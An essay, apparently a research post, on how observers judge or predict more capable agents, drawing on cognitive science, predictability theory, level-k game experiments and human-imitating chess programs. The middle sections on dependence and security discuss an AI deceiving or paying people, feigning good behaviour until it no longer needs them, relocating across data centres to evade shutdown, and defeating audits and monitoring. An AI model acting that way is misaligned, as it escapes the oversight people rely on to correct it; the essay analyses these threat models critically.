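In people, related skills usually go together. Anyone who can solve university-level mathematics problems can add seven ones, so a wrong answer to that sum would make us doubt their answers to the harder problems. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) lists machines of the time that broke this pattern. Programs that easily solved university-level problems failed at 1+1+1+1+1+1+1, and robots with a strikingly human walk fell over if they also had to turn a doorknob.

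Firestone, a psychologist, interprets such failures using Noam Chomsky's linguistic distinction between *competence*, which is what a system knows, and *performance*, which is what it does when it has to use that knowledge. Native English speakers who accidentally say "I swimmed yesterday" still know the past tense of "swim". They may also lose track of a sentence with several nested clauses because it overloads their working memory. These look like failures from outside, as does an English-only speaker's inability to understand Mandarin, but only the Mandarin case is due to a lack of knowledge.

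Researchers can often identify which kind of failure they are seeing by removing a suspected obstacle. Babies who drop their toys may not know that things fall, or they may just have poor control of their hands. To test babies without relying on hand control, psychologists showed them puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated in mid-air. The babies looked longer at the floating objects, as if surprised.

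The same method can confirm a limit. Chimpanzees that grow up among English speakers don't learn to talk, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore had human parents raise a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone considers this safer evidence than their failure to talk that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

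For comparisons between people and machines, Firestone recommends three ways to make the test fair, each based on research into image recognition:

- Give the machine human limits. Changes too small for people to see can make an image-recognition network mislabel a picture. Elsayed and colleagues looked for changes that would still fool networks viewing the picture through a model of the human retina. They found some that made a cat look like a dog to the networks, and also to people who saw the picture briefly.
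- Give people the machine's limits. Some networks confidently label patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle, but they have to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from the same labels, they agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.
- Give each a version of the task that suits it. People can recognise an object from a small patch of a picture, but below a certain size they abruptly fail. Networks got gradually worse on the same patches, which researchers had selected using tests on people. When researchers selected patches using tests on the networks, the networks failed abruptly too.

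In each case, the test produced at least part of a difference that had seemed fundamental to the machine. The exception was a difference found by Kim and colleagues, who trained nine networks to judge whether two shapes were the same. The task is trivial for people, but all nine networks did little or no better than chance. Firestone argued that the test was fair and the difference real. Kim and colleagues went further and described a "fundamental inability" in feedforward networks, which pass information only from the image towards the answer.

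*Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) later reported that visual reasoning tasks might not require feedback. The nine failures were good evidence of those nine networks' limits, but much weaker evidence that every network of that type shared them.

Enthusiasts can also misuse Firestone's distinction by blaming every failure on the test. To avoid this, researchers have to name the suspected obstacle, remove it, test again and accept the result, as they did with Nim.

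Observers may also overestimate the people they compare a machine with. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that critics examine a machine's score sceptically but seldom ask how well people do. It calls judging nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence "anthropofabulation". Someone who forgets how often able people fail will also underestimate how often strong agents fail, as the observer with the 5% figure may have done.

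Erratic performance does limit an agent when a single mistake is fatal, as it can be in surgery. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time, and can't correct its errors, will complete a twenty-step task only about 12% of the time. But if it can start again after each failure, as a burglar often can, and the attempts are independent, it has about a 93% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty attempts.

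### Dependence on a teacher or training data

Even a learner that only copies, which seems the least likely kind to surpass its sources, can do better than each of them if they make different mistakes. Suppose three teachers each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and their errors are independent. A student who always gives the majority answer will be right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of the time, without knowing anything the teachers don't.

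Learners can also improve through practice, which is how Go programs came to outplay their human teachers. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society slowly, but they acknowledge in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the program AlphaZero taught itself superhuman chess with little more than the rules and enough computing power.

No agent, however capable, can know a fact that it can neither observe nor work out from its data, such as the result of a coin toss that left no trace. An observer who wants to infer a limit from missing knowledge should therefore ask which fact the agent needs and what it would take to discover it.

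Narayanan and Kapoor argue that much of our most valuable knowledge is hard to acquire. To learn whether a drug or an economic policy works, someone has to try it on people, and society rightly limits how fast that can happen. They contrast AlphaZero, which learned in a few hours, with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades because each round of learning had to be safe enough for real roads.

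In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which also wrote the rapid-progress scenario *AI 2027*, argues that the real constraint on learning is how much a learner gets out of each experience. Teenagers, for example, learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. The group sees no reason to think that AI can't get better at learning from each experience. It also suggests that a system with a few hundred million conversations a day could learn a lot about people from them.

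The comparison with teenagers is a little unfair, because they have already spent years learning how objects and people move, but it shows that learning to drive doesn't have to take decades of driving. The reply is weaker when the experiment itself causes the delay. A trial that measures whether patients are still alive after five years takes at least five years, however much the learner gets out of the results.

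### What past behaviour leaves open

Even a complete record of an agent's behaviour may not be enough to predict what it will do when conditions change. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much an observer can predict from such a record. It assumes that the agent is competent, meaning that it has learned the true effects of its choices in the environment where the observer watched it. It also assumes that the agent always makes the best choice according to its internal model of the world. The observer knows what the agent is trying to maximise and can see its choices and their results, but not its internal model.

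An agent is *weakly predictable* in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one of its options because that option is worse than some alternative under every internal model that fits the record. It is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out every option except one. With only two options, weak and strong predictability are the same.

Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, which we can call A and B. A patient's recovery also depends on blood pressure, recorded as 0 or 1, and on hidden traits that divide patients into five equally common types. The AI has learned that 40% of patients recover with A and 60% with B, so it prefers B. Doctors then consider using it for patients who take a second drug that sets their blood pressure to 1. The AI could have either of two internal models, which fit all the observations so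 far but predict different recovery rates for these patients:

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Observed so far (both models) | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, model 1 | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, model 2 | 80% | 40% |

With the second drug, the AI would choose B if it had model 1 and A if it had model 2. The models can differ because only two of the five types of patient had a blood pressure of 1 in the original data. The models agree about those two types but differ about how the other three would respond at that blood pressure, which the data don't show.

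We can also calculate how much the possible models can differ. One of the two familiar types of patient recovers with A, and both recover with B, which gives B an advantage of 20 percentage points. The other three types make up 60% of patients and could change this by up to 60 points in either direction, so B's overall advantage could be anywhere from −40 to +80 points. This range includes zero, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. If the unfamiliar types made up only 10% of patients, and B still had a 20-point advantage from the familiar ones, the range would be 10 to 30 points and the observer could be certain that the AI would choose B.

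Watching an agent in several environments can narrow the range. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the observer and the agent know which part of the environment has changed but not how, the observer can't rule out anything, whatever the record contains. Weaker assumptions about the agent also make prediction harder. When the medical AI's beliefs could differ slightly from the true probabilities, the bottom of the range fell from −40 to −55 points.

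A more intelligent observer would face the same limit, because the record doesn't contain the missing information. An observer who could inspect the agent's internal model might do better, and Bellot and colleagues hope their results will encourage work on inferring and designing such models.

The result also limits what an observer can infer from a dependent agent's good behaviour. Suppose an agent has always cooperated with a supplier it couldn't do without, and then finds another. It may have cooperated because it likes to or because it had to, and its record fits both explanations. Bellot and colleagues show that if the agent's real goal has no known relation to the one the observer has been measuring, the observer can learn nothing from the record about what the agent will choose in a new environment.

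### When dependence gives the supplier leverage

An agent's dependence on supplies is weak evidence of what it can do while it has them, but it can give the supplier leverage. How much depends on how long the agent can last without the supplies and how quickly it can replace the supplier. If a data centre has fuel for two days and would need two years to replace its connection to the electricity grid, the grid operator can shut it down. But the operator has little leverage over an AI system running there if the system can move to any of three other data centres within an hour. The suppliers of all four centres would have plenty of leverage over the system if they acted together. Powhatan, the chief whose people's corn helped feed the early English colonists in Virginia, similarly had leverage only while the colonists couldn't get enough food elsewhere.

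Suppliers must also be able to withstand the consequences of using their leverage. A hospital that has reorganised its work around an AI system can switch the system off, but it may then have to cancel operations.

Some people argue that AI's dependence on humans makes it safe. People provide the electricity, chips and repairs that AI systems need, so an AI that destroyed humanity would destroy its own support. People could also cut off a system that misbehaved. This is a serious argument as long as AI can't replace those people. Even AI Futures Project accepts that AI faces more barriers in industry than in other settings, especially where it would need robots and refitted factories, though it doesn't consider these barriers insurmountable.

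An AI that depends on people needs only some of them to help it, and could pay, persuade or deceive them. To people who ask where an AI would get money, Yudkowsky answers that the first humans didn't find any in the forest either. This leaves out how long humans took to develop money that many people would accept, but an AI today would only have to earn or steal money that people already accept. Companies may also reduce AI's dependence on people by automating power stations or chip factories to save on wages. An AI that understood its dependence would have a reason to behave well until it could manage without people.

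These replies show that the protection may be temporary, but it can still be valuable. If an AI needed ten years to build a supply chain without people, humans would have up to ten years to notice and respond. But they would have to recognise the danger in time and still be willing to cut off the supply.

### Slow institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's impact depends on power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment, rather than on intelligence. According to dkalish's *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, people who worry about superintelligence treat greater capability as leading more or less inevitably to greater power, while Narayanan and Kapoor think that this link depends on institutions, incentives and regulation.

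In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates the invention of a method, its development into products, and the spread of those products. He notes that testing a model doesn't show whether products based on it will be useful. Narayanan and Kapoor support the claim that adoption is slow with about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit another crime. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. Narayanan and Kapoor see safety as a major reason, since more complex systems are harder to test for every situation they might meet. For example, a tool for predicting sepsis appeared highly accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

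Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish how many people use AI from how much they use it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Radiology is another example. Prospect magazine reports that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital, uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology. The clinic has still hired 55% more radiologists since the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training them.

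The AI Futures Project replies that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, but the most eager ones determine how fast a technology spreads. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to adopt it. It also argues that AI companies, governments and armed forces will matter most, and that AI companies face little regulation and are good at using their own products. Another reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, though that wouldn't be evidence against its claims.

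The survey of doctors weakens the claim that safety concerns keep AI out of important decisions. But a doctor who asks ChatGPT for a second opinion still decides on the treatment, so widespread use doesn't mean people have handed over power. Slow institutions may also offer less protection against an AI that ignores the rules than against one whose operators wait for permission.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to control AI through audits, monitoring and the usual security practice of limiting a system to the access it needs. The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are valuable while AI is close to human level, but doubts that they would hold against a hostile superintelligence. Ordinary computer security assumes that some parties can certainly be trusted and that attackers will spend only limited resources. The AI Futures Project thinks neither assumption would hold against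 a hostile superintelligence, and compares defending against one to defending against Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. But even intelligence services fail, so the comparison supports the need for stronger defences more than it supports the claim that no defence could work.

### Inferring unlimited power from intelligence

People also make the opposite error of inferring that an agent can do something just because it is highly intelligent. This again ignores what the agent has to work with. For example, titotal's queenless Stockfish lost nine games out of ten to a far weaker player.

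The error can begin with defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) recalls giving this definition to someone, who asked whether it made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel adds that it would also make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. These leaders could achieve so much largely because they controlled governments and armies. If intelligence means power, the claim that intelligent agents are powerful is true by definition and cannot help us predict how a new agent would acquire power.

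MIRI's essay comes close to the same mistake when it credits intelligence, as a single "trick", with curing smallpox, building aeroplanes, cultivating wheat and taming fire. Intelligence was necessary for all of these, but most also took many people, inherited tools and generations of trial and error, so a person with the same brain, alone on the savannah, could not have cured smallpox.

Narayanan and Kapoor object that intelligence is not well defined, especially when we compare species, and can't be measured on a single scale. The AI Futures Project replies that the same objections apply to size. People could argue about whether a long, thin snake is larger than a human, but a jumbo jet certainly is. In the same way, Mozart was more intelligent than a tree shrew, and nobody could make good predictions about either without knowing this. This shows that "much more intelligent than a human"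 can mean something. But knowing that an agent is more intelligent than a human doesn't tell us whether it can overcome a particular obstacle, just as knowing that a jet is larger than a person doesn't tell us whether it will fit into a particular hangar.

Chance is one such obstacle. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, particularly teams of them, at forecasting events such as elections, because people are already close to the limit set by chance. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project sees no reason for the limit to be at the human level. It points out that an observer in 1980 might have put the limit at the level of the best professional pundits, but researchers later identified "superforecasters" who did better. It concedes that forecasting may have less room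 for improvement than most fields.

Fair coin tosses place a real limit on forecasting. A forecaster who observes nothing that influences the toss cannot expect a Brier score better than 0.25, however intelligent they are. Election results are partly unpredictable in the same way, but nobody knows to what degree, so nobody can say how much better than people an AI could become at forecasting them.

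## Experiments on how people judge more able or more powerful people

Economists have used games to study how people predict one another. A player does well in these games by working out what the others will choose. Most of the games give every player the same options and prizes, so a more able player has no more power than the others. This lets researchers study a gap in ability separately from a gap in power.

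### Level-k reasoning

In one widely used guessing game, each player chooses a whole number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to 70% of the average wins a prize. If you expect the others to choose at random, their average will be about 50, so your best guess is 35. If you expect them to have worked that out, your best guess is 70% of 35, or 24.5, and the next step gives about 17. Repeating this reasoning forever leads to 0. Everyone choosing 0 is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing only their own number.

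These figures ignore the effect of your own number on the average, which matters in small groups. In a group of three, if the other two average 50, you would have to choose about 30 to hit the target.

*Level-k reasoning* is a model of players who stop after a few of these steps. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others, and researchers usually assume this player chooses at random. A level-1 player makes the best reply to level-0 players, a level-2 player makes the best reply to level-1 players, and so on.

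Reasoning further than everyone else isn't always an advantage. Suppose the other two players choose 50 and 35. If you overestimate their reasoning and choose 0, the target is 19.8, and the player who chose 35 wins despite having reasoned less than you. If you choose 24, the target is 25.4, and you win.

A level-k player who works out what an opponent will choose after four steps of reasoning has gone through those four steps and can take a fifth. The player can therefore only imagine opponents who reason less far. Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland (2022) point out in *Magic Mirror on the Wall, Who Is the Smartest One of All?* that the model can't represent someone who believes that the opponent is the better reasoner. The restriction resembles Vinge's Principle, because in both cases a weaker party can't reproduce a stronger one's reasoning. It is stricter, though, because a chess novice can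 still know that the opponent is better without knowing the next move, while a level-k player can't recognise a better opponent at all.

### Adjusting to more able opponents

Gill and Prowse (2016), in *Cognitive Ability, Character Skills, and Learning to Play Equilibrium*, tested whether people play differently against more able opponents. They gave 780 students at the University of Arizona the Raven test, a standard intelligence test in which people choose the missing piece of a visual pattern. Students who scored in the top half of their session counted as more able. The students then played the guessing game in groups of three. Some groups contained only students from the same half, and others were mixed. Students knew which half each member of their group had scored in. Each group played ten rounds together, and the winner of each round received $6. After every round, the players saw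 all three numbers and who had won.

The more able students had no clear advantage in the first round, when they chose 42.9 on average and the less able students chose 43.6. But over all ten rounds, the more able students in mixed groups earned $3.56 more than the less able, while the average player earned $20. The two types chose almost the same numbers on average, so the more able students must have been better at judging which number suited a particular round.

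The less able students could also have learned from the others, since they saw the winning number each time and knew which choices came from more able players. Everyone's numbers fell towards 0 over the ten rounds, but the less able students fell further behind in earnings. The gap averaged $0.27 a round in the first half, which could have been due to chance, and $0.44 in the second half. By the last round it was $0.79.

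Gill and Prowse then fitted a level-k model to the choices. In their version, a level-0 player copies the group's average from the previous round. They estimated that more able players reasoned further when their opponents were more able, while less able players on average didn't change. They also simulated how much each type lost over the ten rounds by not reasoning at the most profitable level:

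| Player | Group | Loss compared with the best level |
|---|---|---|
| Less able | All less able | $5.75 |
| Less able | Mixed | $7.75 |
| More able | Mixed | $4.61 |
| More able | All more able | $4.59 |

Facing more able opponents increased the loss by $2.00 for less able players and made almost no difference for more able players. *Cognitive ability and learning to play equilibrium* (Gill and Prowse, 2013), an earlier draft based on the first 510 students, reported increases of $1.62 and $0.27. Both versions reported the same $3.56 difference in earnings, but the later one found a smaller gap in how often all three players chose 0 in the last two rounds. In the draft, this happened 37% of the time in more able groups and 5% of the time in less able ones. In the later version, with 780 students, the figures were 29% and 13%.

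The difference in ability was modest, about 7 points on average in a test with 60 questions. The students may also have doubted that a test of visual patterns could predict how well someone would play a guessing game. And the average could have stayed the same because some students reasoned further against strong opponents while others gave up.

### Expecting more of an opponent than one can follow

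A less able player could fail to adjust to a more able opponent either because they don't expect the opponent to reason further than they do, or because they expect it but can't follow the reasoning. Alaoui and Penta (2017), in *Reasoning about Others' Reasoning*, designed an experiment to distinguish these explanations.

In a simpler game, two players each ask for between 11 and 20 tokens and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of 20 tokens, and if both ask for the same number, each gets 10 extra. Someone who ignores the opponent asks for 20. The best reply to 20 is 19, the best reply to 19 is 18, and so on down to 11, so each number corresponds to a level of reasoning.

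The players were 120 students at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona. Alaoui and Penta divided half of them by degree, into mathematics and sciences or humanities, and the other half by their scores on a test of strategic reasoning. Each player knew their own group and their opponent's. Students in both the stronger groups (mathematics and sciences, or high scores) and the weaker ones asked for lower numbers when their opponent came from the stronger group. This suggests that they took both divisions seriously, although degree subject is a crude measure of ability.

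The weaker students therefore did reason further against stronger opponents, unlike the less able students in Arizona. In an experiment by Agranov and colleagues, which Gill and Prowse cite, undergraduates new to the guessing game also reasoned further in a single round when their opponents were graduate students with some experience of it. The Arizona students may have paid less attention to their opponents' ability because they could see what those opponents had chosen in earlier rounds. The Barcelona players received no feedback between games, so they had only the group labels to judge by. The experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure that this is the reason.

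Alaoui and Penta next gave 80 of the students a short tutorial, which explained how the chain of best replies leads to 11. These students then played again, against opponents who hadn't seen the tutorial. If they had already been reasoning as far as they thought worthwhile, the tutorial shouldn't have changed what they asked for, because nothing about their opponents had changed. If they had stopped because they couldn't go further, they should now ask for less. The average requests changed as follows:

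| Player | Opponent | Change after the tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker group | Stronger group | −1.92 |
| Weaker group | Weaker group | −0.85 |
| Stronger group | Stronger group | −0.71 |
| Stronger group | Weaker group | No significant change |

The tutorial made the most difference to weaker students facing stronger opponents. After it, these students went almost two steps further. Before it, at least some of them seem to have expected more of their opponents than they themselves could work out. This suggests that people can recognise an opponent as more able without being able to predict them.

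The tutorial presented 11 as the choice of "infinitely sophisticated and rational players", which may simply have encouraged students to ask for less. If so, it should have had a similar effect on stronger students facing weaker opponents, but it had no significant effect on them.

### Recognising and misjudging greater ability

After the tutorial, differences in how much the students asked for should mainly reflect what they expected of their opponents. Weaker students facing the stronger group asked for less than stronger students did when facing one another, which suggests that the weaker students thought more highly of the stronger group than its own members did. The stronger students seemed to think less of the weaker group than its own members did. The first difference was only weakly significant, and both interpretations assume that the two groups understood the tutorial equally well.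 Alaoui and Penta did not examine whose judgments were more accurate, so the weaker students may have been overestimating the stronger group, or the stronger students may have been underestimating it.

In this game, you earn less if you underestimate or overestimate your opponent. If your opponent asks for 17 tokens, your best request is 16, which earns you 36 with the bonus. You get only 18 if you underestimate them by two steps and ask for 18, and only 14 if you overestimate them by two steps and ask for 14.

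These students had labels indicating who was probably the better reasoner. Alaoui and Penta ran a second experiment without labels, using 60 students who had scored in the middle half of a test but hadn't seen their results. The tutorial made no significant difference to what these students asked for when their opponents hadn't seen it. Alaoui and Penta conclude that people assume they are more sophisticated than a randomly chosen opponent unless something prompts them to think otherwise. If so, people may often fail to notice greater ability that nobody has pointed out to them. But a null result from 60 students is weak evidence, and a student who expected a typical opponent to stop after two or three steps might have been right.

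A reputation for skill can also mislead observers about what someone will do. In the centipede game, two players take turns to either end the game by taking the larger share of a pot of money or pass and let the pot grow. A player who reasons backwards from the last turn will conclude that the first player should take the money immediately, although both could earn more by passing for a while. Gill and Prowse describe two experiments with competitive chess players, who are used to reasoning backwards. Palacios-Huerta and Volij found that 69% of first movers took the money immediately, including every grandmaster. In a close replication by Levitt, List and Sadoff, only 4% of first movers did so, and none of them were grandmasters.

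An observer who expected such skilled players to follow the theory would have been right about the grandmasters in the first experiment but wrong about all of them in the second. The grandmasters who passed may still have understood the argument, because taking the money immediately is the best choice only if you expect your opponent to take it on the next turn. Even a perfect reasoner may pass if they expect the opponent to pass. An observer trying to predict a grandmaster's choice in this game therefore needs to know what the grandmaster expects the opponent to do.

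### Trusting an opponent's good sense without predicting them

The Barcelona experiments tested players who could be shown how to follow their opponents. Halevy and colleagues studied what people do when they trust an opponent to choose sensibly but can't tell what the choice will be. They designed two games, in which a participant's earnings depend on which of several actions the opponent takes. The table shows what the participant earns, in Canadian dollars, from one important choice in each game:

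| Opponent's action | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier game | $12 | $8 | $0 | not available |
| Harder game | $0 | $12 | $13 | $11 |

In the easier game, action A pays the opponent more than B or C, whatever the participant does. A participant who trusts the opponent to notice this can expect $12 without further reasoning.

The opponent has no such action in the harder game, so the participant has to think about how the opponent will reason. Someone who uses level-k reasoning might start with an opponent who looks only at their own possible earnings:

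1. This opponent picks C, which has the highest average payoff for them. The participant's best reply is the choice in the table, which earns $13.
2. An opponent who foresees this reply switches to B. The participant's best reply is now a different choice, which earns $14.
3. An opponent who foresees *that* reply goes back to C, and the cycle repeats.

At every level, the participant expects the opponent to choose B or C. The choice in the table earns at least $12 against either, and the participant can sometimes do better. A level-k reasoner should therefore value the harder game at more than $12 and prefer it to the easier one.

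A participant who knows only that the opponent is sensible can't rule out actions A and D, because each is also a sensible reply to something the participant might do. If all four actions are equally likely, the choice in the table earns an average of $9. This participant may well prefer the easier game, even though under the level-k model nobody who trusts the opponent should.

Halevy and colleagues had 235 University of Toronto students play these games and two control games. The students first chose their actions, then made a series of choices between playing each game and taking a guaranteed sum, which showed how much each game was worth to them. Every student did both tasks for two kinds of opponent: an undergraduate from any discipline and a PhD student in economics who had taken several relevant advanced courses. The opponents had made their choices in an earlier session, so they couldn't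 react to the students' choices.

In the January 2025 version of the paper, the main analysis covers 343 pairs of valuations from students who played the easier game as a strategic thinker would. In 55% of the pairs, the student valued the easier game at least as highly as the harder one, contrary to the model. The figure stayed close to half when the researchers excluded people who might just like small games or games with a simple equilibrium, and it rose to 64% among valuations that showed confidence in the opponent's good sense. The guaranteed sums went up in steps of 25 cents, so some students may have been misclassified. In 29 of the 343 pairs, the student valued both games at $12.25 but might have preferred the harder one by a few cents. Counting all 29 in the model's favour would still leave 47% of the pairs contrary to it.

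These results are good evidence that many people can trust an opponent to act sensibly without a definite prediction of what the opponent will do. They are much weaker evidence that people do this *because* they think the opponent is cleverer. If that were the reason, more students should have departed from the model against PhD students than against undergraduates. Among the 144 students whom the researchers could compare across opponents, 12.5% fitted the model only against undergraduates, but 16% fitted it only against PhD students. The remaining 71.5% fitted it against both or neither, and those who fitted it against neither may find everyone hard to predict. Some students may even have found the PhD students easier to predict, since economists learn the standard theory of such games.

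The students who preferred the easier game dealt with their uncertainty by choosing one in which the opponent's self-interest was enough to determine the opponent's action, even though they gave up a chance of higher earnings. This works only if the opponent's interests are clear, as they were in a printed table of payoffs.

### Asking players what they expect

Researchers can also ask players directly what they expect. In *Identifying Level-k Reasoning in Repeated Games*, Gill and Rosokha (2026) did this with 394 Purdue University students who played the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. After every round, there was a 75% chance of another.

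The students played 25 of these repeated games against different opponents. At the start of each, they chose from ten complete strategies, such as always defecting or "tit-for-tat", which begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. In the first and last games, they also estimated how many of the others would choose each strategy.

These estimates are needed because two people can make the same choice for different reasons. One student may always defect because she thinks the others choose their strategies at random, which is level-1 reasoning. Another may always defect because she expects the others to reason this way and defect too, which is level-2 reasoning. An observer who saw only their choices couldn't tell which student was using which reasoning, just as an observer who saw only the medical AI's past treatments couldn't tell which of the two possible internal models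 it had.

In the first game, 14.7% of students fitted only level 1 and 20.1% only level 2. By the last game, these figures were 7.6% and 32.7%. Among students who fitted just one of the two levels, those who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of visual patterns were about 9 percentage points more likely to be at level 2. The likelihood of being at level 2 rose by more than that, 22 points, between the first and last games. How deeply someone reasons about others therefore depends partly on practice, and an estimate of their limit from a first attempt may soon be too low.

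Gill and Rosokha compared players by their own ability and matched them with opponents at random, so the experiment doesn't show whether people adjust to a more able opponent. It offers some evidence that ability helps people predict others. Gill and Rosokha report that an earlier analysis of the same data found that students with higher test scores had modestly more accurate expectations by the last game. About a third of students fitted neither level, even though the researchers allowed for mistakes that lost up to 11 or 12% of the possible payoff. The level-k model therefore only partly describes how people reason about one another, even when neither player is known to be more able.

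### Stakes and power

None of the opponents in these experiments, including the PhD students in Toronto, had power over the people trying to predict them. In a workplace, by contrast, an employee may reason better than a manager and still fail to predict the manager's decision, because it depends on information that only the manager has. The employee also has more to lose from a wrong prediction than the manager does, and so has a stronger motive to study the other.

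This motive might make people better at predicting those with power over them. Alaoui and Penta tested a small part of this idea by raising one player's bonus from 20 tokens (€1) to 80 tokens (€4). The opponent's number came from a game in which both players had played for the smaller bonus. The player therefore had more reason to think hard but no reason to expect the opponent to choose differently.

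With the larger bonus, students in the stronger group who faced one another asked for 0.74 fewer tokens on average, which suggests that they reasoned further. The weaker group's requests did not change significantly. A stronger motive may therefore have little effect on people who have already reached the limit of their understanding. But only 40 students took part, and Alaoui and Penta acknowledge that the instructions were complicated.

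The experiment without labels was simpler and had 60 students. Raising only the player's own bonus lowered requests, but the effect was just short of statistical significance. Raising the opponent's bonus as well lowered requests by a further 0.55 tokens, which was significant. Players apparently considered both how well the opponent could think and how much reason the opponent had to think hard. An observer who considers only ability might overestimate a very capable opponent who has little reason to make an effort.

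The less powerful party faces higher stakes, and a powerful opponent can also change the rules, withhold information, or punish wrong guesses. Gill and Prowse asked how far public policy should protect less able people, particularly in markets where some participants can set prices. A seller who sets the price and reasons further than the buyers has two separate advantages over them. The $2.00 that less able players lost by facing more able opponents in the guessing game reflects only the advantage in reasoning, because every player followed the same rules and competed for the same $6.

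## Experiments with game programs and language models

The students in these economic games differed only modestly in ability. Chess programs allow much wider gaps, and researchers can check predictions move by move against the hundreds of millions of games that chess websites keep.

### Strong programs and weaker players

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) tested how well the leading chess programs of the time predicted the moves of weaker human players. They took Lichess games between people of similar rating, sorted them into nine rating bands from 1100 to 1900, and collected about 500,000 positions from each band. In every position, they compared the program's choice with the move the person had played.

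Stockfish matched between 33% and 41% of the players' moves, and the best version of Leela matched 46%. Neither program matched players at one level much better than players at another. One version of Leela matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. Stockfish's strongest version did 5 percentage points better with players rated 1900 than with those rated 1100. Making Stockfish look fewer moves ahead, which is the usual way to give amateurs a fair game, made it weaker without making it play more like an amateur.

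These programs were designed to find the best move, so their scores show how well a strong player predicts others by assuming that they would play the same way. To predict human moves, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained Leela's type of network on human games, 12 million for each rating band. The resulting Maia programs matched 46% to 53% of the players' moves, and each did best on players rated close to those in its training data. Calculating ahead makes a program stronger, but it lowered Maia's accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points.

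Later programs have improved on this. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, replaced the nine separate programs with one that takes both players' ratings into account. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, built Allie, which reads the whole game so far and also predicts how long a person will think and when they will resign. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, introduced Maia-3 and compared it with the others on the same 884,049 positions from fast games:

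| Program | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|
| Maia | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 53.7% |
| Allie, without calculating ahead | 55.7% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

*Matilda* (June 2026) still described Maia-3 as the most accurate predictor of human moves. Maia-3 gets 43% of them wrong, but no program could get them all right, because two people with the same rating often play different moves in the same position. According to *Matilda*, training Maia on one person's games improved its accuracy on that person's moves by 4 or 5 percentage points, but only with at least 5,000 games. A newer method needs about 20 games.

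A strong program that plays as if everyone were equally strong also makes a poor partner. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) paired strong chess programs with the weakest version of Maia, which imitates players rated 1100. In one format, a coin toss before each move decided which partner would make it. One of the strong programs accounted for who might make the next two moves and what the weak players would probably do. This program scored 14% against Leela in ordinary chess, but when each had a weak partner, its team scored 66.5% against Leela's.

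Leela still made better moves than its rival, reducing its team's chance of winning by an average of 1.16 percentage points per move, compared with 1.37 for the rival. But Leela's partner lost an average of 4.21 points per move, while the rival's identical partner lost 3.37. Leela kept reaching positions that its partner couldn't handle. The rival had an unusual advantage because it had a model of every other player in the game.

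A much stronger agent therefore can't necessarily predict the person it faces. It may be able to if it has learned from human behaviour, as the handicapped versions of Leela have.

### Weaker players and stronger programs

No published experiment seems to have measured how well weaker chess players predict a stronger player's moves, but three indirect measurements give some idea.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg counted how often two programs chose the same move. The strongest version of Leela matched the next strongest in 62% of positions but the weakest in only 28%. If one program had predicted that another would choose the same move as itself, it would have been right in the same percentage of positions. This percentage is the same whichever program makes the prediction, so the stronger program has no advantage over the weaker one with this method.

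The version of Maia trained on games by 1100-rated players chose the same move as the strongest Leela in 57% of positions. Many moves in amateur games are obvious, such as recapturing a piece, and both weak and strong players find them. If the chance of a match were 57% on every move and independent between moves, Maia's choices would correctly predict ten Leela moves in a row only about 0.4% of the time. A single amateur would probably do worse than Maia, which picks the move that players at that level choose most often and so avoids many individual blunders.

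Tang and colleagues tested whether models of weaker players could predict the moves of stronger people, and the reverse:

| Model trained on players rated | Weakest group's moves predicted | Strongest group's moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 51.5% | 45.9% |
| 1900 | 48.5% | 53.2% |

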